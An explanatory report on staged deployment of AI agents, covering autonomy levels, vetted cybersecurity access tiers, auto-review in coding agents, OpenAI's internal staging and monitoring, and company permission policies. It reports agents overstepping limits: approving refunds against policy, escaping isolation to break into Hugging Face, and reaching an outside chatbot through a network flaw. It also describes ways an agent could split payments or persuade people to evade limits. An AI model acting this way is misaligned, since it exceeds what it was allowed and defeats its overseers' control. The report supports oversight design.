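# Trading expanded AI autonomy for stricter accountability in staged deployment

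## What is traded when an AI system gets more freedom and its deployer more responsibility?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as sending messages, changing records or moving money. Some AI companies, employers and regulators let such a system do more if the organisation running it accepts heavier duties. The organisation may have to test the system first, report what goes wrong, carry insurance or pay for damage. These arrangements usually run in stages, which are periods of deployment with fixed permissions and duties. A gate is the test that must be passed before the next stage begins.

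An online shop might give an agent that handles refund requests more freedom in three stages. In the first, the agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and drafts a refund, and a clerk decides whether to send it. In the second, the agent issues refunds of up to $100 by itself, and the clerk sees only the larger ones. In the third, it issues refunds of any size without a clerk checking them first. The technology for the third stage is already on sale. AWS announced in *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) that agents on its customer service platform can look up an order, process a refund and update the customer's record without human intervention. Digital Today reported one failure, described by IBM vice president Suja Viswesan, in which a customer service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

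The shop in this example is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI system to work and decides what it may do. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system, and one company can be both. Permission is what the deployer or someone above it allows the system to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person directing or approving each step. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences.

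Under that last definition, there is an exchange only if somebody else (a developer, a regulator, an insurer, or senior management dealing with one of its own departments) can grant or withhold the extra freedom. A shop that raises its own refund limit and answers to nobody doesn't meet this condition.

### What the deployer gains

An AI agent can gain freedom in three ways from one stage to the next. It can get more tools, such as a software function that transfers money. It can get less review. Or it can move into a riskier domain with the same tools and review, such as from handling returned shirts to handling disputed medical bills. Utah's pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions, is a real example of AI entering a risky domain.

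*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's tools and the review of its actions as separate controls. In its example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with no one watching has high autonomy and very little power. An agent that has a web browser and a code editor but usually asks before it acts has more power and less autonomy. A deployment scheme can therefore relax one control and keep the other fixed.

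A person can check the AI's decision before it takes effect (prior review), as the clerk does in the first stage, or afterwards (retrospective review). For retrospective review, the shop might replace the clerk with an auditor who reads 200 of last week's refunds. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that actions open only to retrospective review should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. Refunds don't fit this suggestion neatly, because the shop can mark a payment as an error within seconds, but getting the money back from a fraudster is harder.

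Prior review can also be weaker than it looks. A clerk with hundreds of drafts to approve must review each one quickly, and both papers raise the concern that approval can become a rubber stamp. If the clerk was approving everything without checking it, the shop loses little protection by removing the clerk, and it was less safe in the first stage than its paperwork suggested.

### What the deployer owes

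The deployer shows that the system works before the system gets the new permission. Shavit and colleagues see few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use, because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a twenty-step task without a mistake about 82% of the time. The shop could run its agent on a few thousand old requests and compare the results with its clerks' decisions.

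**Monitoring and reporting during use.** The deployer logs and monitors what the agent does and reports failures. A second AI system can do some of the monitoring, but Shavit and colleagues point out that using the same model for this may double the running cost, and that deployers competing on price will feel pressure to cut back. This is a reason to make monitoring a condition of the permission.

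**Payment after harm.** Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could book at once and claim part of the fare back within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow such claims after booking. The airline had to offer the partial refund anyway because of the chatbot's false description, as Tom's Guide reported in *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible*.

The harm a deployer must pay for depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, the deployer is liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Care means spending effort or money to make harm less likely or less severe, such as by testing, sampling the log or keeping a clerk on. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer's claim, the shop can defend itself by showing that it tested and monitored as a prudent shop would. Under strict liability, the shop pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was.

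The deployer accepts in advance that it can **lose permission** to run the AI system as a penalty. Mitchell (2026) describes a suspension in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*. The toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap mistakenly emailed a customer a new subscription price of $69.50 for 24 rolls when it meant 48. When the customer asked about it, the company's AI agent wrongly confirmed that the price would more than double, and the company then suspended the agent. The company made that decision itself, but when a deployer has traded accountability for autonomy, someone else can require the suspension.

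Stopping an agent is not always simple, either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For four of them, it found no documented way to stop the agent, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

### Five levels of autonomy

A rule that grants an agent more autonomy has to specify how much. Feng and colleagues sort agents into levels by what the user still has to do. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the refund agent.

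| Level | User's role | What the user does | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The clerk handles the claim and asks for an order history or a draft |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can take over at any time | Clerk and agent split the claims, and the clerk can step into any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The agent works through the claims and asks how to treat odd ones |
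| 4 | Approver | Steps in only for blockers and consequential actions | The agent pays small claims; the clerk signs off large ones |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything |

The shop's first stage is close to level 1, since nothing happens until the clerk approves it. The second stage, which lets the agent pay small sums, is level 4, so the step that sounds most cautious crosses three levels at once. A $20 limit and a $2,000 limit are both level 4, because the levels describe a person's role and not the money at stake. A gate defined only by levels would therefore omit the spending limit, which matters most to the shop.

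Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in customer service is arguably the customer. Their autonomy levels are useful here only if the clerk counts as the user.

Feng and colleagues' main claim about the levels is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They imagine giving an agent the same request at every level: "help me understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States." The agent is equally capable each time because its model, tools and computer stay the same. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan, does the data analysis themselves and can take control. At level 4, the agent shows its plan only for information and returns to the user only for things like a password or a final sign-off.

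Morris and colleagues instead proposed levels in 2023 that tie higher autonomy to advancing capability, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. But a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every action, and a mediocre one can run unsupervised on a narrow, harmless task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares such agents to employees, who often need approval for things they can do well. If capability alone determined permission, more autonomy could not be traded for stricter accountability.

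The separation depends on the controls that enforce it. Shavit and colleagues warn that hard-coded restrictions may work less well as agents improve, since an agent might email a person and persuade them to take the forbidden action for it. The refund agent could get around its limit even more easily by paying a $250 claim as three smaller refunds.

In existing products, autonomy often rises without any bargain. Staufer and colleagues applied the five levels to their 30 agents and found that a single product can operate at level 1 in ordinary chat and between levels 3 and 5 in a research mode. On business platforms, people typically build an agent at level 1 or 2, but it then often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a changed record. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions by default, yet agents with automatic triggers can work in the background without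 it. Several such platforms offer safeguards as optional modules that the customer must set up. The deployer therefore takes on both the freedom and the responsibility when it configures the product, and nobody has checked whether it can meet that responsibility. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of a company's own agents, adopts the same five levels and calls for more rigorous governance controls at the higher ones.

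### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy at which a specific agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A third party would issue them, and Feng and colleagues suggest a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a private company.

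The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent for private testing, along with an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent operates at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. This is modeled on the safety case, which argues in the same way that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would run its own tests, then grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. Any change to the agent's tools or surroundings can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then apply again, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. For example, connecting the refund agent to the warehouse database could trigger a renewal.

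Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the mark on all of them, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user joins in, but only to approve or reject actions, as at level 4. If the agent still falls short, the user gives advice, as at level 3, and so on down the levels until the agent passes.

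The test is somewhat inconsistent with the rest of the paper because it measures capability as well as design, which the levels were meant to keep separate. An agent that stops to ask because its designers required it to, and an agent that fails because it is bad at the job, both need help to pass, so both are rated at a low level.

The certificate is also a fairly weak trade of autonomy for accountability. The developer must provide proof beforehand, but the deployer promises no reports or compensation. The certified level may also understate the agent's risks. Feng and colleagues note that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to start earning money on its own, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent.

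### Earned trust and exchanged duties

The shop might lift its $100 limit just because six months went well. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly advises companies to keep people overseeing large refunds, cancelled orders and payments "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The company takes on no new responsibility once it has that confidence. Individual users do much the same. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer individual steps and interrupted more often when something looked wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Their trust grew with use, and no one asked them to take on a duty in return.

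Suppose instead that the shop's payment provider allows unreviewed refunds only if the shop reports every wrong one within two days and compensates customers whose claims the agent wrongly refused. The shop loses the permission if errors exceed 1%. Here the shop accepts new duties in exchange for the agent's autonomy, which is the trade at issue in this section. Many schemes combine the two approaches, requiring a good record before the agent gets more autonomy and imposing heavier duties on the deployer afterward.

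A track record and a duty fix different problems. A track record is evidence about the agent, though it may be poor evidence, since six months of $100 refunds reveal little about $3,000 claims and fraudsters may change their behaviour once they learn that no one is checking. Even with a spotless record, a shop may have no reason to keep checking. A duty may give it a reason to supervise the agent, but provides no evidence about the agent itself, which a shop with heavy liability may never have properly tested.

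### At least one party who answers

Shavit and colleagues were early to describe the accountability side of this trade. In their example, a user outside Japan asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, and the system's deployer could have required approval for purchases. The user could have done the shopping themselves, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each party can blame another, and the blame may fall on one that could not reasonably have prevented the mistake.

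"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes that at least one human entity, which can be a corporation but not an AI system alone, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic AI system causes. This would give someone an incentive to make harm rarer and less severe. The paper also calls for society to agree on baseline practices for developers, deployers and users, including testing, approval for high-stakes actions, activity logs, traceable agent identities and a working off-switch. After an accident, people could then ask who had departed from these practices, and courts could draw on them when deciding what reasonable care requires.

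The paper does not say who the one party should be. It defines the "system deployer" as whoever builds and operates the system around a model, a role that the shop and its software supplier might well share, and it leaves the division of duties within a role for others to settle. The authors also say they do not yet have strong recommendations on how to structure accountability.

"At least one" is easy to satisfy on paper. Suppose the shop signs a contract accepting liability for every wrong refund, and the third stage begins. The shop might then test more, set a lower limit for new accounts and pay someone to read part of the log each morning. Or it might change nothing and treat the occasional payout as a cost of doing business. In the economic model of care, its choice depends on how much the extra effort costs and how much of the loss it would otherwise bear. The shop may bear less of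 the loss than the contract implies. If the developer has given it an indemnity, meaning a promise to cover its losses or legal claims, the developer pays for the wrong refunds even though the shop is liable for them.

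## How do AI developers unlock more for vetted customers and for their own staff?

The clearest cases of developers withholding permission and then granting it on conditions are in cybersecurity. A company's security team may need a model to find a flaw in the company's software and write an exploit, which is working code that attacks through the flaw, to prove that the flaw is real. A thief could use the same code to break in, and might type an identical request. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore block much of this work by default and relax the blocks for customers who have shown who they are and what they do.

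OpenAI started its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By then, its models had gone from completing a few lines of code to working autonomously for hours or days, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Trusted Access became the governance model for Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products. Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program.

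Both programmes let the customer's AI system work in a riskier domain. Neither programme's public page specifies how often a person must approve the system's actions, so a customer that already lets an agent run unattended could presumably do so there too.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Adults, companies and governments can apply for it. Daybreak Red adds advanced security assessments, which can involve attacking a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI accepts applications for Daybreak Red only from organisations.

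Each tier reduces refusals on a different set of models. A Blue customer gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, for example, but needs Red to get fewer from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires Red, a further approval and a verified security setup. The earlier GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model received this rating because, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. A company that OpenAI trusts with one model may therefore have to qualify again for a stronger one.

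Applicants may have to describe their organisation, security skills and planned work. OpenAI weighs each applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved customers must agree to a Cyber Abuse Policy that bans malicious or unauthorised hacking, and they may not build Daybreak access into products for their own customers.

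### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026, with stricter conditions for more dangerous work. Individuals applying for the lowest tier, Defense Access, must provide a government photo ID, a description of their security work, and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

Red Team Access covers exploit development and penetration testing (trying to break into a system with permission). Applicants must be organisations and must attest that they have background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government review every Specialized Access application together. This is the only tier in either programme where an outside body has a published role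 in the decision.

Anthropic also retains participants' data to monitor for misuse, although some organisations have an exemption. By default, the programme requires that people can review alerts from automated safety systems. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't support this yet, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there. Customers accept more scrutiny afterwards in exchange for less blocking beforehand.

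A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs a separate approval. Under the "managed service" option, the firm's staff must review everything before the client receives it, the client may never see the model's raw output, and a named company officer must sign off on the arrangement. This comes closest to the exchange described in the first section, because the firm can use the model more widely in return for accepting prior review and naming a senior person who answers for the service.

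| Tier | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What the customer accepts | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work | Identity and trust checks, declared use, Cyber Abuse Policy, internal use only | Help page gives no procedure |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on stronger models; some specialised cyber models | As for Blue; GPT-6 Cyber also needs a verified security setup | Help page gives no procedure |
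| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of vulnerabilities | Identity checks, declared use, data retention, secure logins | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees a policy violation |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations with proof of offensive security work; up to 75 users | Exploit development, authorised penetration testing | As for Defense, plus background checks, controlled devices and network limits | As above; exceeding the user limit also suspends access |
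| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems; up to 25 users | Testing of critical infrastructure, highest-severity techniques | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on, managed devices and a review involving the US government | As for Red Team |

OpenAI has a similar programme in biology, offering its life sciences model, Rosalind, only to researchers who pass its vetting. Anthropic keeps its safeguards for biology and other fields in place at every one of its cyber tiers.

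Developers also choose some early users themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models to selected partners first, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing is one such arrangement in cybersecurity.

### Which of these duties are new?

Some conditions add little. A customer that promises to test only systems it owns or has permission to test is mostly promising to obey laws against hacking. OpenAI likewise tells Daybreak users that they are responsible for staying within their approved scope.

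Other conditions are new, and software enforces a few of them. If a Red Team customer on Anthropic's developer platform goes over its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down. A workspace also stays inactive until its security settings meet the requirements. Defense Access customers can currently use only access keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, they can't use access keys at all. These rules matter because a stolen key could give the unlocked model to someone the vetting is meant to exclude.

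Anthropic can't easily observe background checks or network limits, so it relies on the customer's attestation. A false attestation would presumably give Anthropic grounds to end the arrangement.

Neither programme's public page requires customers to report accidents, carry insurance or compensate victims, duties that would hold them responsible for carelessness. Vetting makes deliberate misuse riskier, because the developer knows who the customer is and may have a record of what they did. It does less about an honest tester whose agent goes outside the network the tester was hired to attack. That tester may lose access afterwards, if the developer notices.

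Losing access is still a real penalty for some customers. A penetration testing firm that built its service around an unlocked model could lose much of its business, whereas a hospital's security team could switch to the generally available version and accept more refusals.

### Why developers vet, and who gets left out

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Setting one level of refusals for everybody either obstructs defenders or helps attackers. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that asking for identification and professional details reduces the risk of misuse but won't prevent all of it.

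The objection that vetting favours large, established customers has some merit. An individual researcher, however skilled, can't apply for the upper tiers at either company. An in-house red team applying to Anthropic has to prove that its employer runs a security programme, for example with a recognised security certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. A large bank will have several of these, while a start-up may have none.

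A testing firm qualifies under Anthropic's rules with one proof from a list that includes accreditations and a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, a public register of software flaws. A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers, describe its services publicly and supply a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. A six-month-old firm can therefore qualify with a recent CVE credit, but without any of the listed proofs it has to wait. Anthropic also says that Red Team reviews are running past their two-week target, which may add to the delay.

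The lowest tiers are much more open. Open-source maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards can apply to Anthropic's as individuals. The unfairness is mostly at the top, where the benefits are largest. A developer can't remove it just by dropping the paperwork, because a new firm with no history looks the same on paper as a company recently registered by a criminal.

### High-risk uses in law, medicine and finance

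Most customers never apply to a special programme, and the developer's general usage policy sets their limits. For high-risk uses such as legal, medical or financial advice, such a policy may require a qualified professional to review the AI's output and the business to disclose that it used AI. A clinic that uses a model to draft advice to patients would then need a clinician to read each draft before it went out.

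In this arrangement, the clinic decides for itself that it complies and starts work without a prior check. The developer may be able to see the prompt and the draft, but it can't tell from these how long the clinician spent reading the draft. To find out, it would have to ask for the clinic's records or inspect its work.

The review rule also overlaps with existing duties, since a clinician who passes on bad advice is answerable for it even if software drafted it. The disclosure rule probably adds more, and it is easier to check because anyone can see whether the clinic's website mentions AI.

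Joining a vetted programme doesn't lift these general rules. Anthropic's usage policy applies in full to customers in every cyber tier.

### Removing confirmations in coding agents

Coding agents let users expand an AI system's autonomy by changing a setting. Until April 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had two main modes. In Default mode, it works inside a sandbox, a restricted space where it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands. It waits for the user's approval before doing anything else, often a routine action such as a network call. In Full Access mode, the environment enforces no rules.

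A user who switches to Full Access gives the agent far more freedom but takes on no duties beyond the general terms they had already accepted. They don't have to prove their identity, describe the project or promise to read the logs. That makes this safeguard much easier to remove than the one for security researchers, who have to show a passport to get fewer refusals.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stricter mode's constant requests for approval frustrate users and can push them to switch to the looser mode, Full Access. OpenAI responded by adding a third mode, Auto-review, in which a separate AI agent approves or denies the actions that would otherwise wait for a person.

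Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person who would have faced 720 interruptions in the manual mode therefore faced 3, in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction OpenAI reports overall.

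These numbers measure convenience better than safety. They don't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have stopped, and the paper says only that Auto-review catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped. But Auto-review could easily be safer than the fair comparisons, which are a tired programmer clicking through 720 requests and one who has given up and chosen Full Access. Any such gain in safety would come from a better safeguard, since the user's accountability doesn't change.

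Users change their habits as well as their settings. In Anthropic's study, experienced Claude Code users approved less and interrupted more, and they seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with supervising the work as it happens. That can be a sensible use of limited attention, but it only works while somebody is watching, so it doesn't cover an agent that runs unattended overnight.

### When the developer is its own deployer

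OpenAI's employees use new models before customers do, and during that period OpenAI is both developer and deployer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) sets different safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A Japanese news article, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), describes the stages in detail. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

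**Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in an isolated environment without internet access. It says it can't yet prevent harm by relying only on alignment, the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment, and it monitors everything its most advanced models produce.

When OpenAI's staff start using a model, it gets access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before giving the model this access, OpenAI tests how well aligned it is and how easily a monitor could spot misbehaviour. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and others replay past Codex sessions. Staff who use Codex must normally use Auto-review, so they have less freedom over this setting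 than paying customers do.

**Public release.** For its most capable models, OpenAI runs more evaluations, publishes the results and brings in outside testers. It also reviews the alerts its monitors raised during staff use. After release, it investigates suspicious patterns across accounts that it couldn't see by looking at one conversation at a time.

In staged deployment, each expansion of the model's access comes with new evidence and new duties. The duties cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

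The argument for gates this early is that a model can do harm before any customer uses it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that tests just before release don't stop a model from sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company while staff are using it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were still in the research stage, so a gate before staff use would have come too late.

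Staff use has caught problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited trial among employees of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. The episode supports starting with a small group, but it also shows that the tests before staff use had missed these failures.

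OpenAI's ability to withdraw permission has improved since then, partly because of another failure. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It now has a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide, which may have accounted for much of the delay in September. A second change avoids that delay by stopping the job automatically if monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet.

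### Who can refuse OpenAI permission?

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, assigns a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group to recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI says that before a release, the group reads one report on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and another on how well the safeguards work.

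This is an exchange between a company and its own departments. A research team that wants to put a model into staff use needs approval from people outside the team. The procedure does not make OpenAI itself accountable to anyone, and the leaders who make the final decision also want to release the product.

The standards for the evidence reviewers get are also still developing, and reviewers can hold a team only loosely to a vague standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

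In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear route for escalating concerns. Publication would give OpenAI a reason to keep its promises even where an assessor cannot stop a model.

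Legal duties cover staff use less fully than public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses severe risks under Californian and European law. The process applies to models OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to models in internal use, when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

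## How do companies decide what their own agents may do, and who answers for it?

Most companies that run agents didn't build the underlying models and have no research stage in which to hold an agent back. Their internal policies can instead use managers, budgets and access controls to set the terms on which agents run. Under such a policy, senior management or a risk department can let a team run a more autonomous agent if a particular person agrees to answer for it and the team accepts more checks. If something goes wrong, that person faces ordinary workplace consequences, such as a bad appraisal or losing control of a project.

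### What the policy has to settle

Each agent needs a named owner, an employee who can explain what the agent is for and knows how to stop it. Large firms lose track of their agents. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents. Some of these companies had given staff low-code tools, which let people build software with little programming, and ended up with thousands of agents and no matching oversight. One interviewee asked where "the kill switch in the chain" was, and nearly all wanted a register of which agents exist, where they run and who owns them.

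The policy also has to limit the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let software into other systems. Agents usually run with the access of whoever created them. An interviewee in healthcare described how this can expose patient records. An employee who can see the records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who can't, and the colleague can then get the records by asking the agent. A scoped credential avoids this by giving the agent access only to what its task requires. Similarly, if an agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps renting computers, a spending limit stops it at, say, $200.

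Logs should record what the agent did, on whose behalf, and which permissions it had at the time. Without a record of the permissions, an investigator can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or no one had made one.

Companies can require approval from more senior staff for riskier actions, as banks do with large loans. After an incident, they can move the agent to a lower permission level until someone has reviewed what happened. This gives the agent's owner a reason not to report small failures, so companies should use logs that the owner can't edit to decide when to lower the level.

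Elsayed and Jones also report a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. About 80% rated software that blocks an agent from breaking policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. The paper says 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions "highly critical" but doesn't give the share who rated it "critical", so the figures don't show that executives trust software more than people. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Their study is decent evidence of what governance staff worry about, but it did not test whether registers or kill switches prevent accidents.

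### A policy for an agent that changes production software

The invented policy below shows how a company might tie an agent's permissions in production software, the live system that customers use, to people and evidence. "Rollback" means restoring the previous version.

| Level | What the agent may do | Who answers | Evidence required first | What triggers revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | Read code and write changes in a test copy; no production credentials | The engineer who requested the change | An entry in the register; a pass on 100 old tasks | The agent reads data outside its project: switch it off |
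| 2. Deploy with approval | Put a change into production after a second engineer approves it (a senior one for critical services); the credential expires after each use | The approver for the check, the service's manager for the result | 300 proposals with no serious defect; a rehearsed rollback | A deployment without approval, or approvals given unread: return to level 1 |
| 3. Deploy routine changes | Make up to 50 small, reversible changes a day to non-critical services without prior review; spend up to $200 a day | The service's manager | 300 approved deployments with no serious failure; automatic rollback within five minutes; weekly retrospective review of a sample | A customer-facing outage or a failed rollback: return to level 2 |
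| 4. Repair live faults | Choose and carry out repairs across one department's non-critical services; spend up to $1,000 a day | The head of the department | Six months at level 3; drills on a copy of the system; a review by a team outside the department | Use of a credential nobody issued to it, or a gap in the logs: cancel its access and return to level 1 |

At every level, deleting data or changing anyone's access takes two people, because a rollback restores old code but may not restore lost data.

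As companies review fewer changes before they take effect, responsibility moves up the hierarchy. An engineer can fairly answer for a change they have read. Nobody reads most level 3 changes in advance, so the manager who chose to drop the review answers for those changes.

The requirements in the evidence column are weaker than they look. If an agent completes 300 deployments with no serious failure, and the deployments are independent and alike, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. (At that rate, the chance of 300 clean deployments in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%.) At 50 changes a day, a 1% rate means a serious failure every two days on average. Requiring 3,000 clean deployments would lower the bound to about 0.1%, but at level 2 an engineer has to approve each one. Fast rollback and a low daily cap are easier ways to limit the damage from an agent whose failure rate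 is uncertain.

No table can ensure that the accountable person has the power to be careful. A manager who answers for outages can do little to reduce the risk if their boss sets the number of releases per week.

### Capping autonomy at the accountability a company will accept

A policy like this one leaves open how high a given agent should go. Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at ExxonMobil's technology and engineering company, proposed a rule in July 2026. An organisation should give an agent no more autonomy than the accountability it is prepared to accept. They call the permitted amount the Allowed Autonomy Level and divide it into five:

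- **A1:** a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time.
- **A2:** the agent gives advice, and people carry it out.
- **A3:** the agent acts under supervision. A person approves the action, or the company can reverse it or limit the damage.
- **A4:** people set goals and constraints but don't supervise the steps, some of which may be irreversible.
- **A5:** people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions within them.

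Reviewers first rate what the system can do, on a matching scale from C1 to C5. The rating is a ceiling, so a C3 system can't go above A3. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether the company could undo it and who would be accountable. If the risk isn't acceptable, they consider a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to sit between A1 and A3.

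They describe two systems in use, both held one level below the autonomy their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. It can pursue a goal through many steps (C4), but runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other systems that depend on the data. The other helps oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision but only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

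These cases show that a large company can apply the scheme to real systems. Zheng and colleagues give no accident rates for either system and don't compare the scheme with another way of setting limits. They leave for future work the question of whether different reviewers would assign the same level. They justify A3 for the sensor agent partly by saying that its repairs are reversible, but they also warn that a bad repair could lower data quality silently, in which case the company would not know to reverse it.

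The larger difficulty is that "prepared to accept" describes an attitude, and the paper provides no scale for measuring accountability. In practice, companies using its flowchart decide whether the risk is acceptable, which ExxonMobil does with its existing risk questionnaires. A reckless company might be prepared to accept a great deal of accountability, especially if most of the losses would fall on other people. The cap restrains such a company only if a regulator, insurer or customer can enforce the accountability it accepted.

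### Separating technical support, permission and decision

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, a proposal from September, ask a question that the five levels mostly skip: can the company enforce the limits it has written down? They require three things before an agent goes live, and none of them establishes the others:

- **Technical support.** The company has shown that its systems can test, restrict and record the agent in this particular use.
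- **Permission.** Law, contracts and company policy allow the use.
- **An accountable decision.** Someone with authority accepts the remaining risk and the operating arrangements.

A company might have an excellent access-control system and still have no legal right to let an agent read certain files. A director might also sign as the person responsible for an agent whose only spending limit is a sentence in its instructions. Cuneo and colleagues advise enforcing serious prohibitions outside the agent wherever feasible, so that they don't depend on how the agent interprets them.

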